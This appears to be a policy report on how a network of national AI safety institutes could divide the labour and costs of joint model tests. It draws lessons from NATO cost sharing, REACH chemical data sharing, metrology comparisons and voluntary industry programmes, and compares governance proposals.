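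An institute with 4 staff and one with 40 could easily have this disagreement. If each assigns two people to a test, they contribute equal amounts, but the smaller institute gives half its staff and the larger one 5%.

Unequal benefits also make cooperation harder. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) list six earlier studies in which groups reached the efficient outcome less often when players valued the shared good differently. Yu and Kocher found that a leader's good example had only a small effect in such groups. Members of a joint test differ in both resources and benefits, so the average effect of a leader in groups of equals probably overstates what a lead can achieve by example.

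### From student groups to testing organisations

The member that leads a joint test usually controls much of the method, as Singapore did in the tests on leaks and fraud. In the experiments, the researchers make all the design decisions, including the task, the payoffs and what each player can see. The results therefore can't show how members respond when one of them controls the design and can use it to favour its own interests.

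In the closest comparable experiment, Heijden and co-authors (2008) let a team leader decide how to divide the team's output. Most leaders didn't take it for themselves, and their teams performed better than teams that shared the revenue. But dividing money is much simpler than choosing a test method. Team members can see at once that a leader has taken too much, while partners in a joint test may not notice that a scoring rule suits the lead's own priorities.

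The players also had little at stake. The students in Zurich earned about $21 on average, those in Nottingham £11.52 and those in the experiment by Rivas and Sutter €14. An institute's staff spend public money and must justify the spending to a ministry. This could make them less willing to pay for others' benefit, or more willing if the ministry wants to be seen as a good partner.

Organisations have some advantages over anonymous students. Potters and colleagues didn't allow players to talk, whereas the three institutes in the 2024 pilot met every week and could have asked a partner that went quiet what was wrong. Institutes also have names and reputations, so free riding may make others less willing to cooperate with them later. Fischbacher and colleagues expected free riding to be pervasive in anonymous groups, but it may be less common in a network of ten government bodies.

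Players in the leadership experiments could see exactly how much the leader gave. No hours or costs have been published for the institute network's tests, so a member willing to match its partners' effort may not know how much that is.

Researchers have studied leaders much less outside the laboratory. Jack and Recalde found no earlier study of how the example of actual leaders affects voluntary contributions by the groups they lead, so they designed a field experiment to begin filling the gap. The leaders and contributors in that experiment were individuals making their own decisions, whereas an institute's contribution may depend on a budget that somebody else set a year earlier.

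## How older joint programmes handled leads, costs and inactive members

Governments and companies shared costs, chose leads and tolerated inactive partners long before anyone tested an AI model. NATO's accounts show which allies paid for the common defence. European chemical companies must share safety data by law, so they have had to decide how a company that does no testing should pay one that does. National measurement institutes have rules to restrain the institute running a comparison. Two voluntary programmes in American industry show how companies behaved after joining.

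None of these programmes closely matches a joint AI test, but their members were organisations with budgets and bosses, unlike the students in the experiments.

### NATO's armies and pipelines

Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that large allies would spend a bigger percentage of their income on defence than small ones, and checked this against 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. They ranked the countries by gross national product (GNP) and by the percentage of GNP spent on defence, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed).

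The correlation was 0.49, and data for 1960 gave 0.635. Chance alone would rarely produce correlations that high. The pattern also held when Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for income per head, so it didn't arise just because the bigger allies were often richer.

However, the 1964 result depends heavily on a few countries. The United States ranked first by both GNP and defence share, and Luxembourg ranked last by both. Among the other 12 countries, the correlation falls to 0.19. Portugal ranked 13th by GNP but second by defence share, at 7.7%, while it was fighting to keep Angola. Leaving out Portugal alone raises the correlation to 0.73.

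The choice of measure also affects whether a member's share looks fair. Defence budgets pay for more than NATO. The United States, for example, also kept forces in Asia. A percentage of GNP doesn't show how hard the money was to spare. Turkey spent 5.8% of its GNP on defence with an income of $216 per head, while Denmark spent 3.3% with an income of $1,636 per head. Olson and Zeckhauser cite a thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou that judged fairness by how steeply British taxes rose with income. By that standard, the larger European members paid too much, the smaller members too little, and the United States about the right amount.

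Economists who repeated the comparison for later years found a weaker link from the late 1960s, and in some periods none. One explanation is that NATO came to rely more on conventional forces, which gave each ally more reason to pay for its own. A nuclear threat that protects one ally can protect the others at no extra cost, but a division guarding Norway can't guard Turkey at the same time.

Each NATO country paid for its own forces, but the members split the cost of shared pipelines, supply depots and similar infrastructure by negotiated percentages. The table compares the two arrangements for five of the 14 members, using Olson and Zeckhauser's data for about 1960.

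| Country | Share of members' total income | Share of military spending | Share of infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 8.8% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Canada | 4.3% | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Richer countries tended to spend a smaller percentage of their income on infrastructure (a correlation of −0.54), the reverse of the usual pattern. Olson and Zeckhauser had expected infrastructure to differ, because a country that wanted another pipeline paid only its agreed percentage of the cost but had to pay the full cost of another division.

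There were also other explanations for the reversal. The facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries. The bills were also small, so a minor ally could gain some prestige at little cost by paying more than its share. But Britain and Canada hosted none of the facilities, and each still paid a larger share of the infrastructure costs than of the military spending. This suggests that hosting wasn't the only reason for the reversal and that the cost-sharing formula probably had its own effect.

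A cost-sharing formula works only if members pay their shares. The United Nations also assigned each country a share of its costs, but some countries fell behind on their payments. Among 97 members in 1961, those with larger economies tended to pay a higher percentage of what they owed, with a correlation of 0.40.

Members can agree beforehand to split the bills for a shared testing platform or a common pool of computing power, as NATO members do for pipelines but not for their armies. But much of a joint AI test consists of staff time, which produces no bill to split.

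### Chemical safety data under REACH

The European Union's REACH law requires a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year to register it and supply information about its hazards. Companies have registered more than 23,000 substances since the law came into force in 2007, according to *Chemicals compliance*, a page from Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association. Companies that sell the same substance must share data and register jointly so that they don't each repeat the same tests, some of which are done on animals.

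For substances already on the market, the companies involved formed a Substance Information Exchange Forum, and one became the lead registrant. According to *The Registration Process*, a page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, the lead coordinates the joint dossier and files it before the others. Each member then files its own dossier with details such as how much of the chemical it sells and for what uses, but refers to the lead's dossier for the safety studies.

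The regulators left the choice of lead to the companies. According to HSENI, the workplace safety regulator in Northern Ireland, one or more members could volunteer to start a forum, and the forum could then choose a lead, who might be someone else. The national authority could not take an active part.

The lead had considerable power over timing. Members could file only after the lead had sent them an electronic token and its own dossier had gone through. A few weeks before the second registration deadline, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) was still urging leads to file as soon as possible so that members would have time to follow. A member that had paid its share and answered every question could still risk missing a legal deadline because its lead was slow.

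#### Passive members that pay

Guidance published by ECHA distinguishes active members, which lead or take part in the work, from passive or even dormant ones. REACHReady's guide for companies, *Registration as a member of a joint submission* (2019), says that most official guidance is aimed at leads and active members, although many registrants have only a minor role.

A company that wants to register without doing any testing can buy a letter of access, which lets it rely on the data in the joint dossier. It can buy access to the whole dossier or only to the results for certain endpoints, the properties the tests measure. So a company might help test whether a chemical is flammable and buy access to the results on whether it poisons fish.

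A passive member of this kind does little or no work but pays for the data, so it isn't free riding. The institute network has no similar way for a member without staff to pay for its share of a test.

Dormant members did even less, often for a good reason. A company needed only a simple pre-registration to join a forum, and it might later decide not to sell the chemical. HSENI explains that every member still had to respond to requests from other members and give them existing studies when asked. A dormant company with an old study in its files could therefore save the others the cost of a new one.

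#### The price of a letter of access

The lead or its consortium knows what the data cost, but the buyer may not. A 2016 EU regulation on data sharing requires companies to itemise the costs of data and administration, justify the administrative costs, and agree on how to share the costs. If they can't agree, each pays an equal share of the costs that apply to it.

Under ECHA's published principles on what is fair, which cite the regulation, members can't be forced to pay for information they don't need. A member that already has valid data on a property also shouldn't have to pay for that data again, but it should tell the others well in advance, ideally before they commission the same test.

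These principles can make a large difference to a small company. REACH requires more information from companies that sell larger amounts. Suppose ten companies register a chemical. All ten need basic tests costing 20,000 euros, but only the four largest sellers need long-term tests costing another 280,000. The ten companies share administration costs of 50,000 euros equally.

| Method | Each of six small sellers pays | Each of four large sellers pays |
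|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares everything equally | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Members pay only for tests they need | 7,000 | 77,000 |

When the small sellers pay only for the tests they need, 5,000 of their 7,000 euros goes on administration. They therefore have more reason to question the cost of lawyers and meetings than the cost of the science. If the lead quoted a single price for the letter, they couldn't see how much of it went on each.

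Small companies can also have trouble reaching the seller. In questions and answers that ECHA published in 2018, a sales director described struggling to reach the lead registrant about a letter of access. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was. But a buyer can usually get the letter from only one place, and the lead may be a competitor with little interest in helping the buyer enter the market.

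A company that can't reach an agreement may take the dispute to ECHA, which checks whether both sides made every effort to agree. ECHA can give the company permission to use the data, but national courts handle claims for payment. REACH also lets a member submit some information separately if joint submission would cost it too much or reveal business secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead's choice of information. The lead therefore coordinates the dossier but doesn't make the final decision on every study.

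This system can charge passive members because they can't legally sell the chemical without the data or a letter of access. A government that only reads the published results of a joint AI test is under no such pressure to pay. Testers could withhold more of their results to charge for them, but then the public would learn less.

### Measurement comparisons and the pilot laboratory

Most countries have a metrology institute, which looks after the national standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt. These institutes check one another by measuring the same thing and comparing the answers. In one common arrangement, an object such as a metal weight travels from institute to institute. One institute, called the pilot, runs the comparison. (The name has nothing to do with the AI pilot of 2024, which was a trial run.)

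*Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), contains the general rules. The pilot draws up the procedure and timetable, invites the participants, organises the transport, collects the results and writes the report. It normally pays for the organisation and supplies the object to be measured, while each participant pays for its own measurements. The participants can split the costs differently if they all agree.

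The procedure also has to include arrangements for a delay at one institute or a fault in the object. The members agree on insurance, taking into account that each is responsible for damage in its own country. After the damage in the AI incidents involving Irregular, by contrast, the companies and the evaluator were still giving different accounts of who was responsible.

#### Limits on the pilot

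A pilot could favour itself, because it writes the procedure, receives everyone's results and has its own result to defend. A committee of experts therefore decides which of the most important comparisons to hold. The procedure must state in advance how the pilot will calculate the reference value, the figure against which it compares everyone's results. All the participants, and then the committee, must approve the pilot's report.

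If a result looks wrong, the pilot asks the institute to check its arithmetic but doesn't reveal whether the result seems too high or too low, or by how much. If the institute finds no numerical error, the result stands.

Once the participants have seen one another's results in the first draft, they can still correct slips such as a typing error or the wrong unit. They can remove or change a measurement for any other reason only if they all agree that something outside the institute's control spoiled it, such as a fault in the travelling object. An institute can't withdraw a result merely because it differs from the reference value.

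As a further safeguard, the pilot could lodge its own result with someone else before it sees any of the others. BIPM's general rules don't require this, although the procedure for a particular comparison could. BIPM's guidance on length measurements suggests that the pilot enter results into a spreadsheet as they arrive, to catch blunders early, but a pilot that hadn't finished its own measurements would then know what answer to expect. BIPM's *Guidelines for CCPR Key Comparison Report Preparation* (2019), which covers light measurements, has participants verify their reported results before the pilot writes the first draft. This protects them against copying mistakes but doesn't stop the pilot from knowing what answer to expect.

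#### The AI pilot under metrology rules

In the AI pilot, Singapore corrected its maths score after the three institutes had shared their code and logs. Under metrology rules, Singapore would have learned only that its score looked odd. It might have found the parsing fault, which resembles a transcription error. But the token limit was part of how Singapore had run the test, so it would probably have had to keep a score that was too low because of that limit.

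| | Metrology comparison | AI pilot of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What an institute learns about its odd result | That it should check its figures | The other scores, code and logs |
| What it can correct | Numerical and copying errors | Any fault the group finds |
| Main gain | Agreement between results is good evidence | Members find out why results differ |
| Main risk | A fixable fault stays in the results | Members stop looking once the scores match |

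Hiding the direction of an error matters because people search selectively. Suppose a model's true score is 96%, but an institute makes one mistake that lowers the score by 6 points and another that raises it by 2, so it reports 92%. If the institute knows that 92% is too low, it will look for mistakes that lowered the score. It will find the first and report 98%, but it may never look for the second. If it knows only that the score is wrong, it has to look for both kinds of mistake.

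The AI institutes did publish both of Singapore's scores, so readers can see how far apart the results were before anyone compared them. It would also be unfair to hold a first attempt to the strictest rules. Metrologists also hold less formal trials, and BIPM's *CCEM Guidelines for Planning, Organizing, Conducting and Reporting* (2017) describes such trials in electrical measurement as a way to prepare for and gain experience with a new subject. Their results don't normally count as sufficient proof of what an institute can do. The AI pilot had much the same purpose, and joint debugging suits it well, but joint debugging would be a poor way to certify that each of the three institutes can get the right answer alone.

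Metrologists can also assume that a metal weight has a true mass, whatever method an institute uses to measure it, and BIPM treats the reference value as a close approximation of the true value. AI testers can't assume the same about a model's score. The three institutes in the AI pilot each prompted the model differently, so the average of their reading-comprehension scores wouldn't be the model's true score.

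#### Why institutes take part

Metrology institutes have a strong private reason to do careful work, because each advertises its measurement abilities in a public database and the comparisons supply the evidence for those claims. If a result contradicts an institute's claims, the regional organisation has 90 days to send a plan for correcting the problem. If the plan hasn't worked within six months of the problem's discovery, the organisation must ask for the claims to be greyed out in the database. An institute that thinks its result was unrepresentative can ask for a second comparison with the pilot or another participant, but this counts as a new comparison and doesn't erase the old one.

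Most institutes don't take part in the main worldwide comparisons, and the rules allow for this. When one object has to travel to each institute in turn, the committee typically limits each region to three participants. The regions then hold their own comparisons, preferably including at least two institutes that took part in the worldwide one, so that the others can link their results to it. An institute's absence from the worldwide report is therefore weak evidence that it is inactive.

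The rules on credit are also clearer than in the AI tests. Authors must have made a substantial intellectual contribution and be able to defend it to outside experts. Supervising a laboratory or providing money earns an acknowledgement at most. Since every participating institute has to carry out measurements, each will have at least one author. The agent test's list of contributors is more inclusive, but readers can't tell from it who designed the scoring and who commented on a draft.

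### Responsible Care

A company can join a programme, announce that it has joined and then change nothing. Many American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could check whether chemical companies that had promised to improve did so.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, started the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public had a poor opinion of the whole industry. Every member company had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

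The codes didn't specify how much a company had to reduce its pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

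King and Lenox's study, published in 2000, covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 were by 1996. The researchers gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than their peers, were large, had well-known names, or worked in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox had expected this, because such companies had the most to gain from the protection of a respected programme.

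From 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was fairly small, at 0.045 a year on the study's scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. When King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that removes lasting differences between companies, the estimated gap was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. That estimate of the programme's effect relies only on the few companies that joined or left during those years.

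King and Lenox also looked at how the yearly rate of improvement changed after the programme began. The table shows their summed estimates for members and non-members, in percentage points a year.

| Estimate | Change for non-members | Change for members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, basic method | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Companies, fixed effects | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Facilities, basic method | +13.1 | +5.7 |
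| Facilities, fixed effects | +19.3 | +10.7 |

King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster than they had before. The company estimates fit that conclusion, but the facility estimates suggest that members sped up too. Non-members gained more in all four rows. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing the attention of campaigners and others to the companies that hadn't joined.

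The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half. The study doesn't cover whether members had fewer workplace accidents or handled emergencies better, though the codes addressed both.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why such programmes can fail. Bad performers may join to hide among good ones, and members may slacken after joining because nobody can see what they do. Staying out can also be attractive. Nash, who studied similar codes in other industries, observes that companies can enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining.

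#### Outside audits

Responsible Care later became stricter. Replying to the findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing as remarkable for an industry in economic difficulty.

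These accounts are evidence that the rules changed, but neither measures whether pollution fell as a result. The outside verification in the 2002 reply was for security, and a company with good security can still pollute. To find out whether the audits worked, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with non-members for the years after the audits began.

The American nuclear industry offers some evidence that outside enforcement works. The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's judgement that the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with one another, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain its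 success.

### Climate Challenge

Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The industry hoped it would make regulation unnecessary. The national trade organisations signed a general agreement in 1994, and individual utilities joined between 1995 and 1999. Each utility chose its own target for 2000 and promised to report its progress every year. There was no penalty for missing a target, and a utility could leave at any time. By the end, the department had signed 124 agreements with utilities that together had produced about 60% of the industry's carbon emissions in 1990.

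Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 utilities, some of which never joined the programme. They classed utilities that signed up at the official ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners and those that signed afterwards as late joiners.

As a group, participants did not cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants. Early joiners did, but late joiners did not. An earlier study by Eric Welch and colleagues also found no significant difference between participants and non-participants, but it covered only 1995 to 1997 and the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains.

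Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute the difference to the pressures on each group. Early joiners faced more political pressure in their states and depended more on regulators. They were also better known, had closer links to the trade association and had helped to write the programme's rules. Late joiners had invested less in environmental improvements beforehand, and some may have joined mainly to avoid standing out. Nine months after the ceremony, for example, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined.

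The study calls participation symbolic if a utility joined without improving its performance, whether or not it joined for show. A late joiner might have meant to cut its emissions and failed, or run out of time. A utility that signed in March 1995 had almost six years until the end of 2000, while one that signed in 1999 had less than two. Power stations take years to build or convert, so the shorter time could explain part of the difference between early and late joiners.

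### Why the companies that joined were different

In both industry programmes, companies chose whether to join, so the effect of joining is hard to measure. Suppose early joiners of Climate Challenge would have cut their emissions by 6% without the programme, and non-participants by 2%. Researchers would see a difference of 4 percentage points even if the programme had no effect.

This is a serious possibility, because early joiners had already started to invest. They also had a reason to put their cuts on record, since the Department of Energy had suggested that utilities might receive credit for them if the government later introduced emissions trading. The study is therefore better evidence that early and late joiners were different kinds of company than that the programme caused early joiners to cut emissions.

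Responsible Care attracted companies that already polluted more than their peers. That could bias the results in either direction. Dirty companies may have cheap improvements left to make, and King and Lenox found that poor performers tended to improve faster the following year, which they allowed for when comparing members with non-members. But members might have been more careful about reporting their emissions, which would have made them look dirtier than they were in 1990.

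The evidence from the two programmes also differs on latecomers. King and Lenox found little sign that companies joining Responsible Care after 1990 differed from the original members. NIST's consortium has grown by about 80 organisations since its launch, and it would therefore be rash to assume that the newcomers are less serious than the founders. Many of them had no regulation to head off and no bad reputation to repair. The consortium also publishes nothing like the emissions reports that let researchers compare companies' promises with their actions.

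## Proposals for dividing the work more evenly

Adan and colleagues found that Kenya wrote tasks for the agent test but had no recorded model runs. They then drew up five conditions for future joint tests. Anyone can use a test's published record to check whether it met them.

| Condition | Kenya in the agent test |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one family of tasks, including its measures and scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote fraud tasks but didn't lead a strand or set the scoring |
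| Each participant gets model access and computing directly, not only through the lead's platform | Not met |
| Terms of access are in writing, cover several years and include renewal | No public evidence |
| Tasks reflect each participant's own risks, and testers validate the automated judges in each language | Partly met: the test had Kenyan tasks, but the judges did badly in Kiswahili |
| Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build | Partly met: Kenyan staff are co-authors but have no documented right to rerun the test |

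A participant that met all five conditions could repeat the test without the lead. A network that needs only one good result does not need participants to be able to do this, so the case for each condition depends partly on its cost.

### What the conditions would cost

An institute that leads a family of tasks decides what counts as harm in those tasks, which Kenya couldn't do. The multilingual test had five harm categories and the network has ten members, so the members would have to split the categories or lead them in pairs. If each leader also wrote its own scoring rules, the results could be as hard to combine as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A few common measures would help, but the members would still have to settle who writes them.

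Direct access takes less work than it seems, because each participant must be able to run the test but can run only part of it. In the multilingual test, two models produced 1,398 answers per language, or 13,980 in ten languages. Ten institutes would produce the same total if each ran a different language, but 139,800 answers, most of them duplicates, if each ran all ten. However, testing agents takes far more computing, and every institute would need someone who can operate the software.

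Closed models are harder to share. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advise against giving the whole network access to unreleased models because, they argue, some members have weaker cybersecurity and companies probably prefer to deal with one government at a time. Their advice doesn't rule out direct access in joint tests, which have mostly used open-weight models.

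However, access to a model may not be enough. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Adan, Guest and Araujo think testing software is safe to share, but that institutes might withhold their techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Prompting can greatly change a score, as it did in the 2024 pilot, so a member with the model but not the techniques might miss a danger.

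Written, multi-year terms would protect participants from losing access between tests, but the institute leading the tests may have no such protection. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies voluntarily let the UK institute test their models and can stop at any time. The UK could therefore promise a partner three years of computing, but couldn't guarantee access to a company's closed model for that long.

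The time needed to validate a judge is easier to estimate. To measure the share of unacceptable answers the judge misses to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need up to 96 unacceptable answers. In Japan's check of the multilingual test, about 14% of answers were unacceptable, so reviewers would have to read about 690 answers to find 96. At two minutes per answer, this would take 23 hours per language, and agent tests would take longer.

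The condition doesn't specify how good a judge has to be or what happens if it fails. If testers dropped every language with a bad judge, they would stop testing some of the languages where models may be least safe. To keep testing those languages, people would have to read all the answers.

The right to publish and reuse is probably the easiest condition to meet, because the multilingual prompts and the two main testing platforms are already public. The main objection is that a participant might leak secret questions. Written terms could let participants reuse those questions but not publish them.

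### The case for specialising

A small institute may not want to lead anything. If leading a family of tasks takes two people six months, an institute with four technical staff would spend a quarter of their time for the year on it. Such an institute might prefer to check one language well and spend the rest of the year on problems in its own country.

Before the network's first meeting, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The paper warns that equal responsibilities could add needless costs and put pressure on institutes that aren't ready. It suggests that the American, British and Singaporean institutes take on more, while members such as Kenya and Australia contribute in more specialised ways until their institutes mature. Australia took on a much larger role within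 a year.

Institutes could also specialise by function. Experts at a workshop described in *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards or coordinate others' work. But CSIS found that most members planned to do the same seven kinds of work, including research, testing and publishing guidelines, so some would have to give up part of their plans to specialise.

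The main danger is depending on a partner that leaves. The Future Society's *Safer together* favours specialisation because it reduces competition for scarce experts, but warns that a political dispute could end cooperation in a critical area. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that this is already happening, and that the network's coordinating role has become "increasingly nominal" since the United States withdrew from joint testing. This is slightly overstated, since nine members completed the agent test without the United States and the network published a guide in 2026. The nine members used the American institute's version of a hacking benchmark, which was available without the institute's staff. Published tools can therefore soften the loss of a partner, but they can't replace its experts.

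A network could also protect itself against losing a partner by making sure that two members can do each job the test cannot run without. It would then pay for duplication only in those jobs. Exchanging staff is one way to train the second member, and CSIS considers research exchanges relatively inexpensive.

Specialisation is also a poor defence of the current arrangement if small members didn't choose it. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from documents whether Canada, or possibly Kenya, agreed to leave the model runs to others. At almost no cost, a coordinator could ask every member before a test which jobs it wants, and publish the answers alongside the jobs it got.

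### Pooling staff and recruiting the public

Countries too small to run a full institute could share one. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an institute for the whole continent that would test African models and study risks in the region, building on Kenya's experience in the network. The institute could spread the fixed cost of computing and specialists over many governments, but they would still have to agree on who pays, where to put it and which languages to test first.

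An institute can also ask the public to help. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). An American exercise enrolled 457 people, who attacked three models through tasks such as getting a meal planner to give harmful advice. Thirty of the highest scorers then took part in a second exercise at a conference. In the third, Singapore worked with partner institutes to look for bias across nine countries and languages.

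This lets a government with few specialists contribute something valuable, since its citizens know local customs and insults. It doesn't necessarily give the government more control, because the organisers still choose the models and scoring rules. The paper was written partly by people from Humane Intelligence, which organised the exercises, and from the Singaporean agency that took part in the third, so its conclusion that the method works and can spread needs an outside check.

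### How unequal the institutes are

In 2024, CSIS estimated that most members had budgets of around $10 million a year and that established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff. The UK was the main exception, with about £50 million ($65 million). Canada had promised C$50 million over an unspecified period, and the EU AI Office expected to have about 50 people in its safety unit.

The funding gap between the UK and US institutes has since grown. The American institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, a 2026 opinion column, puts the UK institute's annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly $86 million at the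 2024 exchange rate. The British government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't give the number of years the money covers.

On these figures, the UK institute's budget is between eight and nine times the American institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six, perhaps because it counts different spending, and adds that the UK institute has more than three times the staff.

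Funding doesn't fully explain which institutes lead. Singapore led all three joint tests, yet CSIS didn't list it among the exceptions to the $10 million norm. An institute that gets more money also can't hire staff immediately. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector.

### Who should lead and who should vote

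CSIS proposes that members' influence should eventually match what they contribute in time, money, expertise and other resources. This would encourage members to contribute more, but it would also give the most influence to the members with the most resources. For example, if votes were allocated by budget, and the UK had $86 million while the other nine members had $10 million each, the UK would hold 49% of the votes and could largely set the agenda.

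CSIS, whose paper Microsoft supported, expected the rule to favour the American and British institutes. The record of the three tests would give Singapore a stronger claim than the United States.

Rotating the lead would spread influence regardless of size. CSIS objects that rotation can be ineffectual and that each leader may favour its own interests during its term. The Future Society adds that the network would lose knowledge at every handover. Both objections are more serious for a whole network than for one part of a test. For example, a new lead for the fraud tasks could work beside the old one for a round before taking over. Rotation made no significant difference to contributions in the laboratory experiment that tested it directly.

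A permanent secretariat would keep that knowledge in one place. The Future Society argues that a secretariat in one country could be stable but biased towards its host, while one inside a body such as the United Nations would have more legitimacy but might move slowly. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest combining permanent staff from the most developed institutes, probably the UK and US, with one to three rotating members. The US was absent from the agent test a year later, which shows the risk of choosing permanent members by their current strength.

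A secretariat would relieve leads of organising meetings and chasing drafts. It wouldn't translate prompts or annotate answers, so participants would still have to share most of the work of a test.

### Membership tiers and activity requirements

Adan, Guest and Araujo also propose three kinds of membership:

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Voting, leading working groups, using all shared resources | Taking an active part in everything |
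| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | Joining working groups, using some resources, observing decisions | Contributing to working groups |
| Observer | Other governments, companies, universities and international bodies | Joining particular projects | Giving expert advice |

Tiers let a network include more countries without giving each of them secret material or a vote. They also make inactive membership less misleading, because nobody expects an observer to run tests. But an associate cannot vote on the rules that might help it become a core member. Under such a system, Kenya might well have been an associate in 2024, and it would have had no say in how to score the fraud tasks it wrote the next year.

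How much participation the network requires of core members matters more than the principle that they should take part. A duty to take part in everything would be too strict if the network applied it literally. Only Singapore and the UK have a recorded role in all three joint tests, so the network would have two core members. If it instead required a recorded role in at least one of the last two tests, all ten members would qualify, including the United States based on some "input and analysis".

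A member could also meet a loose requirement by commenting on one draft. A better rule would let each member choose a specific job, such as annotating one language by a certain date. A member would move to a lower tier only after missing two jobs without explanation, and could return by completing one. This would be less wasteful than expulsion.

CSIS would ask countries to show a minimum of expertise and capacity before they join. That would reduce the number of passive members but also exclude countries that hoped to gain expertise by joining.

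*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stronger incentive as part of a treaty on developing AI. Countries without certified regulation of advanced AI would be unable to import the most advanced chips. This would be a disproportionate penalty for failing to annotate answers.

### Pooled funds

Members that can't do some of the work themselves could contribute to a common fund, which would pay for work by members that are able to do it but lack the money. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest using such a fund for a secretariat and for working groups whose members lack resources. Contributions could be voluntary at first and later follow a formula based on factors such as national income.

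Under an income formula, the United States would pay the most, although its institute has the same budget as in 2024. Someone would also have to decide whether France pays twice, since it belongs to the network both directly and through the European Union.

The UK institute already runs a pooled fund for research on making AI behave as intended. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and its backers included Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. So governments and companies will pay into a fund led by one institute, at least for research.

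Testing is a harder case, because OpenAI's £5.6 million would then help pay for tests of OpenAI's own models. Non-cash gifts raise the same problem. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that a £165 million British biosecurity initiative will also get up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. A testing fund that relied on such credits might have trouble testing a company that withdrew them.

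Companies could instead develop and run standard tests together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that direct agreements between companies allow closer technical work and more binding commitments than an industry body does. Such agreements would make free riding easier to punish, but outsiders would have no part in designing the tests.

### Three ways to split one bill

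Suppose four institutes plan a test that costs 100. The platform, scoring rules and shared analysis cost 60, however many languages the test covers. Each institute also adds one language, which costs 10. Their annual testing budgets are 500 for the lead, 250 for B, 150 for C and 100 for D. The table shows what each institute pays, with the share of its budget in brackets.

| Institute | Equal split | Own language, and the lead pays the 60 | By capacity |
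|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 25 (5%) | 70 (14%) | 50 (10%) |
| B | 25 (10%) | 10 (4%) | 25 (10%) |
| C | 25 (17%) | 10 (7%) | 15 (10%) |
| D | 25 (25%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |

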